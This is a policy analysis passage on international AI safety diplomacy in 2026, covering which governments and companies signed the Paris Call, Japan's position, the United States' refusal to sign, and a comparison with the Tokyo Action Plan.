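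Some evidence suggests that Japan did not sign. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed. The Japanese government does not appear to have publicised a signature, which would be odd if it had signed, because Japan wants to lead in AI diplomacy. The Dutch list may also contain mistakes. It leaves out Sakana AI, a Tokyo company on the Canadian list, and all four civil-society groups. An official could conceivably have replaced the Japanese company with Japan by accident, but that would not explain the addition of Britain and Sierra Leone.

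Japan very probably signed, since an official list names it. Ziegler probably relied on an early, unfinished list that did not include Japan. Signing would also fit Japan's other commitments. In a 2026 joint statement on AI, Japan and France stressed the need for deeper cooperation on the safety and security risks of AI models, and Macron backed Takaichi's bid for a summit.

### What Takaichi told the meeting

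Takaichi joined online and said the most advanced AI posed new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to cooperate because the effects cross borders. According to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), a Jiji Press report, she also wanted more international discussion of how to support innovation while managing risks. She repeated that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon.

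Her emphasis had changed since her message to the Tokyo meeting in March, which did not mention loss of control. This was partly because the audiences differed. The Tokyo meeting included many countries that want help using AI, while Macron had invited the heads of leading laboratories to talk about danger. But her warnings in July and her cybersecurity measures in the autumn suggest that her priorities had changed too.

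Jiji did not report any new Japanese commitment, so Japan's signature matters more than the speech. By signing, Japan promised to protect whistleblowers and to work on common tests.

### The American position

The United States took part in both the October and November meetings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined Macron's discussion, but the United States did not sign the Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either.

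The American government does not seem to have explained its decision, but a likely reason appears in its earlier statements. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Vice President JD Vance said there that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Computer Weekly reported that he also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said America "cannot and will not accept that".

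The Paris Call could raise the same objection. Its signatories want developers to comply with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, but they do not say whether those are the authorities of the developer's own country or of every country where it operates. In the second case, an American company could face demands from several foreign regulators. But the text lets each government set its own standards, so the United States could have signed without changing any law. It may have been less worried about the declaration's requirements than about later measures that might follow from it.

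The United States did cooperate on AI technology supply. It joined the Quad's October plan to widen access to AI in the Indo-Pacific. On 16 November, *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported another effort with some of the same partners. The Trump administration therefore seems willing in 2026 to discuss frontier risks with its allies and work with them on chips and infrastructure, but not to sign shared safety commitments like those in the Paris Call.

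Britain, by contrast, refused to sign in 2025 but is on the Dutch list for 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

### A broad agreement and a narrow one

Of the nine governments on the Dutch list, Japan, Finland and Norway had also taken part in the Tokyo meeting at ministerial level. At least seven of the nine belong to the Friends Group. The other two are Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and Sierra Leone was not yet a member in February.

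| | Tokyo meeting, March 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 34 members present, plus Brazil as an observer | 9 signatories |
| Role of companies | Partners that attend and lead projects | Signatories with commitments of their own |
| Subject | AI governance and social deployment | Safety and security of frontier AI |
| Specific promises | Workshops, courses, a comparison of rulebooks | Shutdown mechanisms, disclosure, whistleblower channels |
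| Means of checking | None | Role for national authorities and outside evaluators, but nobody to monitor the Call |

The Paris Call is more specific than the Action Plan about what developers should do, and company heads signed it, which makes clear who is responsible. But it gained less strictness from its small membership than one might expect, given that fewer governments had to accept each sentence. It uses phrases such as "where appropriate" much as the G7 did in 2023, and it sets no dates, while several projects in the Action Plan had them.

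The Call is also missing some important governments. Of the G7 countries, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are on the Dutch list. Germany and Italy are not on it, although the German developer Black Forest Labs and the Italian developer Domyn signed. The largest gap is the American government, which has the most direct authority over Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and is therefore best placed to enforce the promises those companies made in Paris.

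Of those absent from the Paris Call, the United States, Germany and Italy belong to the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, and Google reports to the Process through the OECD. But this wider group asks for less than the Paris signatories do. A company that has made promises under both can use its OECD report to show how it is keeping its Paris promises, for example by describing who can stop a model during training. The Paris signatories did not ask companies to do this. They mentioned the Hiroshima Process in their preamble and pointed to the network of government evaluation institutes for cooperation on testing.

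Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, so it could reach the governments missing from Paris. It would also be much harder to agree there on anything stricter than the Call.
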